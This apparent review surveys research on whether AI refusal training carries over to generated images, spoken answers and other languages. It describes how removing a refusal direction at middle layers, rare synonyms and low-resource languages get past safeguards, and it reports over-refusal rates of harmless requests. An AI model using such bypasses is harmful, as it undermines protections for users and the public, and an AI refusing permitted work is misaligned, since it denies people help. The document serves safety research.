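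Their measure was the refusal margin for the first token of the answer. It is similar to the one described earlier, but compares all the listed refusal openings with all the listed compliance openings, instead of only the most likely of each. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
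| Speech connector | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Refusal openings were typically about 940 times as likely as compliance openings before the removal and slightly less likely afterwards. Removing random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02. In the other four models, the largest effects were also in middle-to-late layers of the backbone, and removing the direction at the connector had little effect in those for which Foo and Lee report a figure.

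When Foo and Lee removed a direction calculated from written requests while Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken ones, the effect was 99 percent as large as when they removed a direction calculated from speech. This suggests that the model's refusals of written and spoken requests depend largely on the same part of the backbone. However, the recordings were word-for-word readings of written prompts, so the model may have been working from something like an internal transcript.

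Foo and Lee say they have found where the refusal margin depends on this direction, not where the model computes the refusal. At layer 8, for example, activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there had hardly any effect. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one layer loses the direction, but layer 15 also has a large effect on its own and could account for much of the fall.

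These results also call for caution because the harmless requests came from templates and were phrased differently from the harmful ones. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still much larger than at layer 8. The speech components play some part too, since switching off the audio encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7.

A lower margin didn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10 percent of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. The latter two models, both built on Llama 3.1, started with higher margins, which may still have favored refusal after the direction was removed.

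The study measures written answers to spoken requests, so it can't show whether a model refuses differently when it speaks.

There appears to be no equivalent study of image output. The method would be fairly easy to adapt to a single-stream model: researchers could calculate a refusal direction from written requests, remove it, and measure whether the start-of-image token becomes more likely after a harmful image request. A model that generates images from noise has no first token to measure. Its backbone might represent a request as harmful while the image generator, which has never learned to use that information, produces the image anyway. Layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni shows that a network can contain information that has little effect on its output.

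### Unexplained blocks and models without filters

A chat model that declines the instructor's request can give its reason and offer the labelled diagram instead. After a system-level block, the instructor may have to guess whether the cause was the word "bleeding", an uploaded photograph or something in the finished picture. Rewording the request helps only if the word was the cause. A check of the finished picture can also give different results for the same request, because the generator produces a different picture each time.

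Filters can also enforce a rule correctly after misclassifying the input. When GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children. A classifier decided whether an uploaded photograph showed a child. In OpenAI's test, it found 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, which is a sensible choice for safety. However, an instructor who wanted to add a wound to a photograph of a young-looking adult volunteer could still have been refused, with no way of knowing that the volunteer's apparent age was the reason.

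Replacing a harmful request with a safe one avoids the error message but can leave the user just as unsure what happened. The instructor might get a picture of a bandaged leg and conclude that the model had misunderstood. Shi and colleagues count it as a failure when a model does something similar with an impossible request, quietly changing the task into one it can do. OpenAI's safety tests count a harmless picture as a success. Each standard is reasonable for its purpose, and a written note saying what the model had changed would satisfy both.

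Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but whether they also get its refusals depends on where the decision to refuse is made. If the model has learned to refuse, that behavior is in its parameters and comes with the download. A filter is a separate program, which the developer may not publish and the user doesn't have to install. The official default configurations that Lee and colleagues used showed no sign of a filter.

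A developer who wants an open model to refuse requests for harmful images has to train the refusal into the model, and the software released with it has to let the model reply in text when asked for an image. Otherwise, whoever builds a product on the model decides what to refuse. Two companies could offer the same version of BAGEL with the same refusals in text but quite different rules for images.

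## Does refusal training in text reach generated images?

Written examples can teach a model to decline image requests, but the model may not refuse the same request in other words, and it remains able to draw what it declines. It is much less clear whether a model that has learned not to write something will also decline to draw it. The closest study, *Modal Aphasia*, compared two wordings of an image request rather than written answers with drawn ones.

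Four researchers at ETH Zurich published *Modal Aphasia* in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They use the term for a model that can draw something from memory but can't describe it correctly in words. In medicine, aphasia is the inability to produce or understand language.

### Posters that ChatGPT could draw but not describe

*Modal Aphasia* describes an August 2025 test in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5, drew nine famous film posters from memory and described the same posters in separate conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist for each poster and graded the answers, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. The drawings failed about 6 percent of the items and the descriptions failed 45 percent. ChatGPT's description of a Harry Potter poster included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the real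 poster or in ChatGPT's drawing.

The checklists exaggerate the gap somewhat. Some items penalise invented details that the grader had already noticed in the answers. Only the descriptions contained invented characters or objects, so they were almost bound to fail those items. Without those items, the published counts for one grading run still show a sevenfold difference, with 43 errors in 122 items for the descriptions (35 percent) and 6 for the drawings (5 percent).

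A bigger problem is that a separate image model may have drawn the posters, in which case the result may partly reflect a difference in knowledge between two models. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 or Grok 4 because none could reproduce the posters accurately.

### The same gap in open models

The controlled experiments in *Modal Aphasia* avoid this problem. The researchers trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw 600 synthetic portraits, each from an invented person's name. They updated only the text backbone, which also writes the models' answers, so everything the models learned had to be stored there. Both models drew the right eyes, hair and accessories most of the time. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

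The second experiment used 840 abstract images with made-up words for each shape, colour, pattern and position. The models drew combinations missing from the training data, so they had learned what each word looked like and not just memorised pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its images, but when asked which position a word meant, it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Harmon's results are harder to interpret because it often gave incoherent written answers, which the researchers excluded when calculating its accuracy.

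In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three models 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey, which appeared in the training pictures but never in the text. Training a model on drawing might make it worse at answering questions, so they added 10,000 unrelated written questions and answers to the training to reduce this risk.

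They then trained the models further on half of the facts, using examples in which a model draws the object, looks at its drawing and answers a question about it. The last two columns of the table show the results for the other half.

| Model | Correct in pictures | Correct in text | Text, after extra training | Same, drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
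| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Random guessing would give about 16 percent in text. Li and colleagues describe the initial result as partial transfer, but BAGEL and GLM-Omni did no better than guessing. Most of SenseNova-U1's advantage came from the category of questions about which of two countries on a map was larger. With 50 questions per category, some of that advantage could be luck.

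The last column is more informative. After the extra training, GLM-Omni got none of the jersey numbers right when it answered directly, and 36 percent right when it drew the jersey first. It had learned some of the numbers but could recall them only by drawing the jersey first. In *Modal Aphasia*, telling ChatGPT to "visualize" a poster before describing it had not helped, probably because ChatGPT couldn't draw while reasoning.

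### From text to pictures

These experiments all test whether knowledge learned from images transfers to text. Safety training usually depends on transfer from text to images, because developers teach the model a rule in text and want it to apply to the images the model generates.

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers from Meta and the University of Oxford trained models on simple computer-generated scenes. They removed one concept at a time, such as the colour yellow, from the image-generation data but kept it in captions and in questions about images. The models could draw a missing colour or shape no better than models that had never encountered it. They did somewhat better with spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects. A rule against pointing a weapon at someone involves a relation, so it might carry over better than a rule against one kind of object,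 but the experiment didn't test rules.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*) changed facts in the text backbones of three unified models and checked whether the models' images changed too. After an edit that makes apples blue, for example, a model asked for a picture of an apple should draw a blue one. The editing method that worked best for images changed 76.3 percent of the facts in BLIP3o-4B's text but only 18.5 percent in its images.

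Differences in wording explain a good part of that loss. Gao and colleagues count an edit as successful in text if the model completes the edited sentence with the right first token. When they put the same object in a realistic scene, the success rate in text fell by roughly 70 percent. The image prompts also differed from the edited sentences, so many edits would probably have failed even if the model had answered those prompts in text.

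Some of the loss is specific to pictures, though. When BLIP3o-4B was made to write out its reasoning before drawing, its text included the new fact in 53.2 percent of cases, but only 19.3 percent of the pictures showed it. Poor drawing may explain part of this gap, since changes of shape were especially hard to draw even when the text included them.

Gao and colleagues also looked at the representation that the language model passes to the image generator. They measured how far an edit changed its direction with this formula:

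- change = 1 − (cosine similarity between the original and edited representations)

The value is 0 if the direction stays the same. In Ovis-U1, another of the models, the value was 0.018 after an edit and 0.154 when the edited model also reasoned in writing. The share of facts that appeared in its pictures rose from 9.7 to 28.3 percent. An edit can therefore be strong enough to change the next word but too weak to change the picture.

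This weak connection matters most for a model whose image mode has no refusal step, because the only way such a model could apply a rule learned in text is to draw something different from what the user requested.

### Teaching Janus-Pro to refuse

The safety experiment in *Modal Aphasia* uses pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for content that a developer wants to block. The researchers first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when prompted with "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google. They then trained it to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet, some deliberately misspelled, and to accept 110 harmless image requests. The refusal training did not include the rare phrase.

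Janus-Pro refused 89 percent of plainly worded requests but only 24 percent of those with the rare expression. It never refused the harmless test requests. When the researchers bypassed its decision on whether to refuse and made it start an image, it could still draw feet.

The 24 percent is an average over three training runs. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72 percent of the time. The standard error is about 24 points, as large as the average. All three models refused the rare expression less often than the plain wording, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The researchers sent each request 512 times but used only two requests for each wording, so the results are weak evidence about other phrases.

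*Modal Aphasia* concludes that the refusal "primarily applies in the text modality". The experiment doesn't support this directly, because in both cases the user asked for a picture and Janus-Pro chose between a written refusal and a start-of-image token. Only the wording changed, so the 65-point difference could be due to poor generalisation from one wording to another.

The form of the training may still have mattered indirectly, because Janus-Pro had learned the rare expression only as a label for pictures. If it couldn't identify "secondary balance units" as feet in text, nothing would have connected the phrase with the requests it had learned to refuse.

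The most useful control would be a second rare expression that the model learns only from written definitions. Neither expression would appear in the refusal training. If the model refused both equally rarely, unfamiliar wording would be enough to explain the low refusal rate. If it refused the one it learned from text much more often, the way it learned the concept would be affecting its refusals. This comparison would work even if the model drew the second expression badly, because the model decides whether to refuse before it draws.

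Researchers should also include a strange expression that has nothing to do with feet, because the third model might have learned to decline odd-sounding requests, in which case its 72 percent would not reflect any understanding of the expression.

Testing whether refusal training in text carries over to images would require a different experiment. Researchers would have to train a model to refuse only written descriptions of feet, then ask it for pictures using the same wording. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, and no repetition of the original safety experiment.

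### Four explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons why refusals might not reach pictures, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model stores concepts separately for text and pictures | It refuses an expression learned from pictures less often than an equally rare one learned from text |
| Refusal depends on wording | It refuses both expressions equally rarely, including when the user asks for text |
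| Safety data contains too few image requests | It refuses to write about something but draws it when asked in the same words, until training includes more image requests |
| Refusal blocks access but leaves the ability intact | It draws the content whenever something skips the decision to refuse |

The simplest explanation for the feet experiment is that refusal depends on how a request is worded, and there is good evidence for this elsewhere. For example, Show-o2 refused openly harmful written requests but not UniSAFE's routine-sounding ones. Pham (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, found a related weakness in methods that remove concepts from image generators. Those that identify a concept by a single keyword are brittle, and using a varied set of prompts removes it more reliably.

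The shortage of image requests is also a plausible explanation. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* notes that unsafe multimodal training data is substantially harder to collect than unsafe text. In the feet experiment, 110 image requests were enough to make the model refuse most plainly worded ones, but a real policy covers far more than one kind of picture.

There is more evidence of separate storage for facts than for refusals. The invented faces and jersey numbers show that a model can learn something in a form it can't use in text. But *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) suggests that models represent harm in related ways. Its method translates a safety direction from a language model for use in separate image generators, such as Flux and Qwen-Image, which then produce fewer unsafe pictures. The translation uses only safe data. This doesn't show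 that ordinary text training would have the same effect, because the researchers had to build the translation.

The feet experiment confirms the prediction about blocked access. This isn't surprising, because the refusal training covered only the model's reply before the picture begins, so it was unlikely to remove the model's ability to draw. This explanation is compatible with the other three. It accounts for what the model can still do after a refusal, but not for why it refuses some requests and accepts others.

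### Removing a concept

A developer could also try to remove a harmful concept from the model, which researchers call *unlearning*. If this worked, the model would not produce the harmful picture even if it skipped the decision to refuse.

No study appears to have directly tested whether unlearning a concept in a unified model's text also removes it from the images the model generates. The closest studies use models that take images as input but produce only text. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on several such models. Unlearning with text alone transferred poorly to questions with an image, while unlearning with both text and images transferred better to text-only questions. A developer who tests only text questions could therefore conclude that a concept is gone when an image can still elicit it.

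*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) recommends testing every concept both with and without an image. If a model fails to name a person in a photograph but still answers written questions about that person, it has lost the link between the face and the name, not its knowledge of the person. A unified model would need a third test that asks it to draw the concept.

Image generation could also help distinguish forgetting from refusal. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses separate training signals for the two, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. If a unified model outputs text saying it doesn't know what an open fracture looks like but then generates an accurate image of one, it still has that knowledge.

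Other methods target image output directly. *EAR* (2025) removes concepts from models that generate images token by token. It trains them to produce parts of a substitute image where the unwanted concept would have appeared. The paper describes such methods as still scarce for these models.

A developer may sometimes want a model to unlearn something only in pictures. The first-aid instructor needs a model that can explain an open fracture accurately, even if it can no longer draw a photorealistic one. If unlearning in pictures left the model's text unaffected, the developer could remove the gore and keep the medical knowledge.

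## Are spoken answers less safe than written ones?

When a request is plainly harmful, the words of a spoken answer are probably about as safe as those of a written one. It is hard to conclude more, because most studies vary the form of the request rather than the form of the answer. Nearly all of them also grade text, so they can't show whether a model's voice is unacceptable even when its words are acceptable.

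### Three ways to produce a spoken answer

In a pipeline like ChatGPT's first voice mode, a text-to-speech system reads a finished written answer aloud, so the spoken words can differ from the written ones only if the system misreads them, which is rare. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that in transcripts of speech from several such systems, between 1 and 5 percent of the words were wrong. In transcripts of human recordings, 1.4 percent were wrong, so some of the errors came from the transcription.

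A text-to-speech system that reads a model's written answers aloud may add no safeguard. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional text-to-speech systems read harmful text aloud without refusing, while those built on language models often refused. With a conventional system, any refusal therefore has to come from the language model that writes the answer or from a filter.

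VoiceChat, an open model from September 2026, writes and speaks in parallel. Every 80 milliseconds, a speech encoder passes the latest sound to a language model, which predicts either the next piece of text or a padding token that stands for silence. A separately trained speech decoder turns the text into sound one step later. The decoder works only from the text, and its error rate was about 2 percent, so the user should hear nearly the same words that the model wrote.

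The text can still differ from what the original language model would have written. NVIDIA trained that model further to respond to sound, and further training can weaken refusals, as it probably did in several unified models. A spoken answer can then be less safe even if the decoder reads the text aloud perfectly. Unless the developer delays the speech, filters also have little time to act, because the decoder starts on each piece of text about 80 milliseconds after the model writes it.

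Other models predict the speech itself. GPT-4o did this with the same network that wrote its text, and Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, represents the user's speech and its own as parallel streams of audio. Such a model generates the voice along with the words. Even if it also predicts a text version of its answer, it predicts the sound separately, so the sound may not match the text. In rare cases during OpenAI's testing, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

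### Spoken requests are a different question

People usually read an assistant's answer when they type and hear it when they talk. If spoken conversations are less safe, the model may be worse at recognising spoken harmful requests, or it may recognise them equally well but give less safe answers when it speaks. Most papers test only the first possibility.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, sent the same requests to speech models as text and as synthetic speech. The table shows their English results for a clear voice without background noise. "Refused" is the share of plainly harmful requests that a model declined or answered only with safe help. "Leaked" is the share of answers that contained the user's credential in a privacy test, where the user mentions a credential, such as a card number or a password, and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it.

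| Model | Refused, written | Refused, spoken | Leaked, written | Leaked, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0% | – | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 19.4% | 81.1% |

Almost all refusals carried over to spoken requests, and both Gemini models refused more often when the request was spoken. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that refusals of written and spoken requests depend largely on the same part of the backbone.

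Wang and colleagues conclude that the protection of credentials in written answers does not carry over to spoken ones. Gemini 3 Pro did leak them far more often in speech. But the three open models in the table leaked about as often in both forms, and with roughly 200 English requests per test, differences of 7 points could be due to chance. These models protected credentials so badly in writing that their spoken answers could not be much worse. The result is best read as a finding about Gemini, the only family in the study with a clear loss of protection.

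The expected behaviour in this test is also debatable. A person who dictates a card number and asks an assistant to check it may well want to hear it read back, as a telephone clerk would do. Gemini may have learned to do this in speech. That habit can't fully explain the result, though, because Gemini 3 Pro also became worse at protecting other people's secrets, such as a health problem that the user wanted to pass on. Across English and Chinese combined, it leaked such secrets in response to 8 percent of written requests and 37 percent of spoken ones.

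When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash whether spoken English items contained sensitive information of this kind, it answered correctly 98 percent of the time, so the models did not simply fail to detect the credentials.

The judge model in this study, DeepSeek-V3, is a text model, so it assessed the text of the answers, not the audio. The results therefore concern the words that models produce in response to speech.

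### An older comparison with mixed results

An earlier study of ten models, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), mainly examined how the emotion in a user's voice affects safety. As baselines, the researchers sent the models written and neutral synthetic-voice versions of all 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection of openly harmful instructions that Peng and colleagues extended.

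A program searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and GPT-4o judged whether the answers followed the request and contained harmful information. Both methods work on text.

| Model | No refusal phrase, written | No refusal phrase, spoken | Unsafe, written | Unsafe, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
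| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| SpeechGPT | 8.8% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% | 82.7% | 23.7% | 34.2% |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.3% | 84.2% | 45.2% | 64.0% |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4% | 79.6% | 48.5% | 72.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that safety is more fragile in speech than in text. They base this on the unsafe-output rate averaged over six emotions, which rose in six of the ten models. With the neutral voice, which is the fairer comparison, the rate rose in five and fell in five. The large increases all occurred in models that were already very unsafe in writing.

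Speech looks much less safe when measured by refusal phrases, which nine of the ten models used less often after spoken requests. For SALMONN 7B, the share of answers without such a phrase rose by 63 percentage points, but the share of unsafe answers rose by only 11. Many of the additional answers must have been harmless, perhaps because the model misunderstood the spoken requests.

Searching for refusal phrases can also undercount unsafe answers. GPT-4o judged 48.5 percent of SALMONN 13B's answers to the written requests unsafe, but only 30.4 percent of the answers lacked a refusal phrase. At least 18 percent therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still judged unsafe. Either the model apologised and then complied, or GPT-4o misjudged the answers.

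Results for a single model can also conflict. Qwen2-Audio was slightly safer with spoken requests here, but Aloufi and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge, found it less safe with spoken requests.

### What a voice adds to a request

A model should sometimes judge a spoken request differently from the same request in writing, because the recording may contain information that the text lacks. Wang and colleagues tested this with sentences that are harmless as text but whose sound gives a reason for caution. In one example, a child asks how to use a power drill.

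When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child in 90 percent of cases, but it took this into account in only 0.5 percent of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro took it into account in 39.5 percent of its answers, and in 85 percent when the researchers wrote in the prompt that the speaker was a child. Gemini could evidently adapt its answers to a child, but often didn't when it had only the audio to go on.

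In one of these tests, a user asks about a sensitive subject, such as a pregnancy or a layoff, while other people are audible in the background. Bystanders would hear a spoken answer, but a written one would stay fairly private on the user's screen. GPT-4o-Audio answered 91.5 percent of these requests without a warning, whereas Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or withheld the answer in 94.3 percent of them.

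A user's voice can affect whether a model refuses a request, even when it shouldn't. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often audio models refuse harmless requests that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 percent of them in a male voice and 41.8 percent in a female one. By contrast, OpenAI found no variation in GPT-4o's safety behaviour across user voices, including 27 English samples from speakers from many countries.

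### Evidence on spoken answers

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* from August 2024 compares the model's safety in text and audio. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech with a text-to-speech system, played them to GPT-4o and graded the replies. OpenAI reported that refusals transferred well from text to audio.

This test is closer to our question than the studies above because GPT-4o spoke its answers. But OpenAI changed the format of both the request and the answer, so the two effects could have offset each other. It also graded only the text of the spoken replies. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Live don't compare spoken answers with written ones.

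A good way to isolate the effect of speaking would be to compare a spoken model with the language model it is built on. NVIDIA warns that VoiceChat's safety "may be weaker" than that of its underlying language model, but gives no results for the two on the same requests.

NVIDIA did measure how VoiceChat responded to the AdvBench requests when they were spoken in a synthetic voice. The table compares its refusal rate with those of other open models that can listen and speak at the same time. It also shows their scores on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question.

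| Model | Harmful requests refused | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceChat | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| DuplexCascade | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | 97.3% | 31.0% |
| Moshi | 44.2% | 25.9% |
| PersonaPlex | 8.1% | 24.4% |

DuplexCascade is a pipeline, and Freeze-Omni adds speech to a frozen language model. Both refused nearly every request, as expected if the text model's refusals remained intact. Moshi, which generates speech directly, refused less than half. The two models with the lowest refusal rates also did no better than guessing on the science test, but general weakness doesn't fully explain the difference, because Freeze-Omni scored only slightly above guessing and still refused 97 percent of requests. Because the models have different backbones and training data, the table can't show that direct generation itself weakens refusals.

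VoiceChat's backbone did change during training, and it still refused all 520 requests. NVIDIA attributes this to explicit safety training on about 48,000 spoken conversations, which made up 3.4 percent of the samples in the last training stage. NVIDIA started from a base version of its Nemotron language model, so VoiceChat may have learned much of its refusal behaviour from these conversations. The safety training taught VoiceChat which text to produce after a harmful spoken request, but did not train the speech decoder, which sets the sound of the voice.

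### What the 520 requests leave untested

AdvBench is now an easy test. In Feng and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-Omni had already produced refusal phrases for 518 of the same 520 requests in a neutral voice. Even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent on similar requests.

Other kinds of requests could give very different results. The AdvBench instructions are openly harmful, and a model that refuses them may still comply with requests that sound routine, as Show-o2 did in writing. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested refused far less often, in both text and speech, when users pursued a harmful aim over several turns. Gemini 3 Flash refused 92 percent of plainly harmful spoken requests but still repeated most of the credentials it heard.

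A test with only harmful requests also can't detect over-refusal. VoiceChat's science score shows that it doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In *AOR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 refused 65.8 percent of the harmless requests spoken in a neutral voice. A model that scores perfectly on AdvBench might still refuse to help a first-aid instructor who asks aloud how to treat a stab wound.

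NVIDIA does not specify whether its evaluator read VoiceChat's text stream or a transcript of the speech. The words would be nearly the same either way, because the decoder makes few errors. But neither text includes the voice itself, so the evaluator could not assess how the answers sounded.

### Harms that a transcript misses

Someone who grades only the words of a spoken answer will give it the same mark however it sounds. If the instructor asks for a narration of the road accident and the model reads it in the voice of a real local paramedic, the transcript is the same as it would be in a standard voice. It is also the same if the model sobs, sounds menacing or speaks suggestively. A transcript of a song may preserve the lyrics but not the melody, and most transcripts leave out screams and gunshots.

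*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a collection of more than 10,000 clips that includes many such cases. Some combine a public figure's voice with misinformation, others a child's voice with sexual content, and the collection also includes sounds without speech. To make the unsafe clips hard to detect, the researchers discarded candidates that a moderation system could identify from the transcript. The collection therefore shows that harms of this kind exist, but not how common they are. It also tests detectors, not voice assistants, so we can't infer how often any assistant would produce such audio.

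Audio models were poor at detecting risks in clips with speech. Gemini 3 judged 36 percent of these clips correctly and GPT-Audio 29 percent, where a correct judgement had to identify both the risk in the sound and the risk in the words. Kang and colleagues observe that such models often recognised the harmful content but missed whose voice it was. For sounds without speech, both models got more than 70 percent right.

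Their own detector, AudioGuard, checks the two separately. One part of it scores the sound, for example for a public figure's voice, and another transcribes the speech and scores the words, for example for misinformation. If *s* is the sound score, *c* the content score, and *a* and *b* are thresholds, a rule for this combination would be:

- block the audio if *s* ≥ *a* and *c* ≥ *b*

Neither the voice nor the claim would be enough alone. A developer can also adjust such a rule for a particular product without retraining the detector.

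AudioGuard correctly classified 83 percent of the clips with speech. The comparison favours it, because the researchers trained it on their own categories of risk. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For one group of clips, they report that AudioGuard identified the sound risk correctly 79 percent of the time but both risks correctly 89 percent of the time, and the second figure can't be higher than the first. The general audio models probably do perform poorly, but the size of AudioGuard's advantage is uncertain.

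### How developers restrict voices

OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to speak only in a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It trained the model to answer in the selected voice, and a classifier compared the speech with that voice while the model was talking and stopped the output if the two did not match. This protects people whose voices OpenAI has never heard, whereas a detector that looks for imitations could be trained to recognise celebrities but hardly every private individual.

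In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. In English, about 4 percent of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that conversations in other languages might end more often than necessary.

OpenAI set separate rules for singing, mainly because of copyright. It built filters to block music in the output, and during the limited early test of Advanced Voice Mode it told the model not to sing at all. OpenAI also blocked the output if a transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language. This rule might have stopped the instructor's accident scene even if the model would have narrated it calmly.

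VoiceChat copies its voice from a three-second recording. When NVIDIA tested the decoder on speakers who were not in its training data, it reproduced their voices fairly well at first, but the resemblance faded over four turns. The refusal test does not measure this ability. If VoiceChat agrees to narrate the accident, its refusal training does not prevent it from doing so in the paramedic's voice.

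Limiting a model to preset voices doesn't control its tone. A sobbing or threatening delivery of harmless words in an approved voice could pass both a speaker check and a transcript check. Audio models may be too unreliable to judge the tone. The best one that Wang and colleagues tested could tell an angry voice from a neutral one in only 64 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for human listeners.

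## What does the safety gap between languages teach?

Language models had a similar consistency problem before unified models existed. They had learned to refuse mostly in English, and in 2023 researchers found that they gave more harmful answers in languages with little training data. Some recent open models have almost closed this gap on average, so its history suggests what might work for images and speech. The comparison is limited because a model that answers in Bengali can also refuse in Bengali, while many image generators have no way to refuse.

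### How researchers found the gap

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 315 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into nine languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train most language models. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each had more than 1 percent; Arabic, Korean and Thai each had between 0.1 and 1 percent; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each had less than 0.1 percent.

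They sent the requests to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, machine-translated the answers back into English, and used GPT-4 to label them safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows the unsafe-output rates.

| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Three languages with much web text | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Three with a medium amount | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Three with little | 14.9% | 10.2% |

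The averages hide ChatGPT's very weak result in Bengali. Its rate there was 28 percent, so its average for Swahili and Javanese must have been about 8 percent, lower than for the middle group. The amount of web text in a language was only a rough guide to ChatGPT's safety in that language.

Because the requests were matched across languages, the study also shows how often the safety of an answer depended on the language. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language for 45 percent of the requests, but in English for only two of the 315. So for at least 44 percent of the requests, it answered safely in English but unsafely in another language. This inconsistency is hard to see from its average unsafe-output rate outside English, which was 10 percent.

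*All Languages Matter* (2023) found the same pattern in four models. A better-known figure from that year is 79 percent for GPT-4 in low-resource languages (those with little training data). According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), that figure comes from research on deliberate attacks. It is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users would have seen.

### The gap in recent models

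In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests, replaced the harmful key terms with placeholders and translated the rest. They then filled the placeholders with new harmful terms, and separately with harmless terms to measure over-refusal.

| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, translated | Harmless requests refused |
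|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Only Apertus and Olmo show the expected gap. Llama was less safe in English, but this may be because the translated requests use different key terms from the originals. GPT-OSS is safe in every language partly because it refuses so many requests. Its measured over-refusal rate is probably an overestimate, because human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked.

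An average over 60 languages can hide weak safety in individual languages, like that seen in Bengali. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older model, in languages that safety studies rarely cover. The model failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. These numbers count every answer that isn't a refusal, so they may include incoherent replies. In Belarusian, for example, the attack success rate was only 16 percent.

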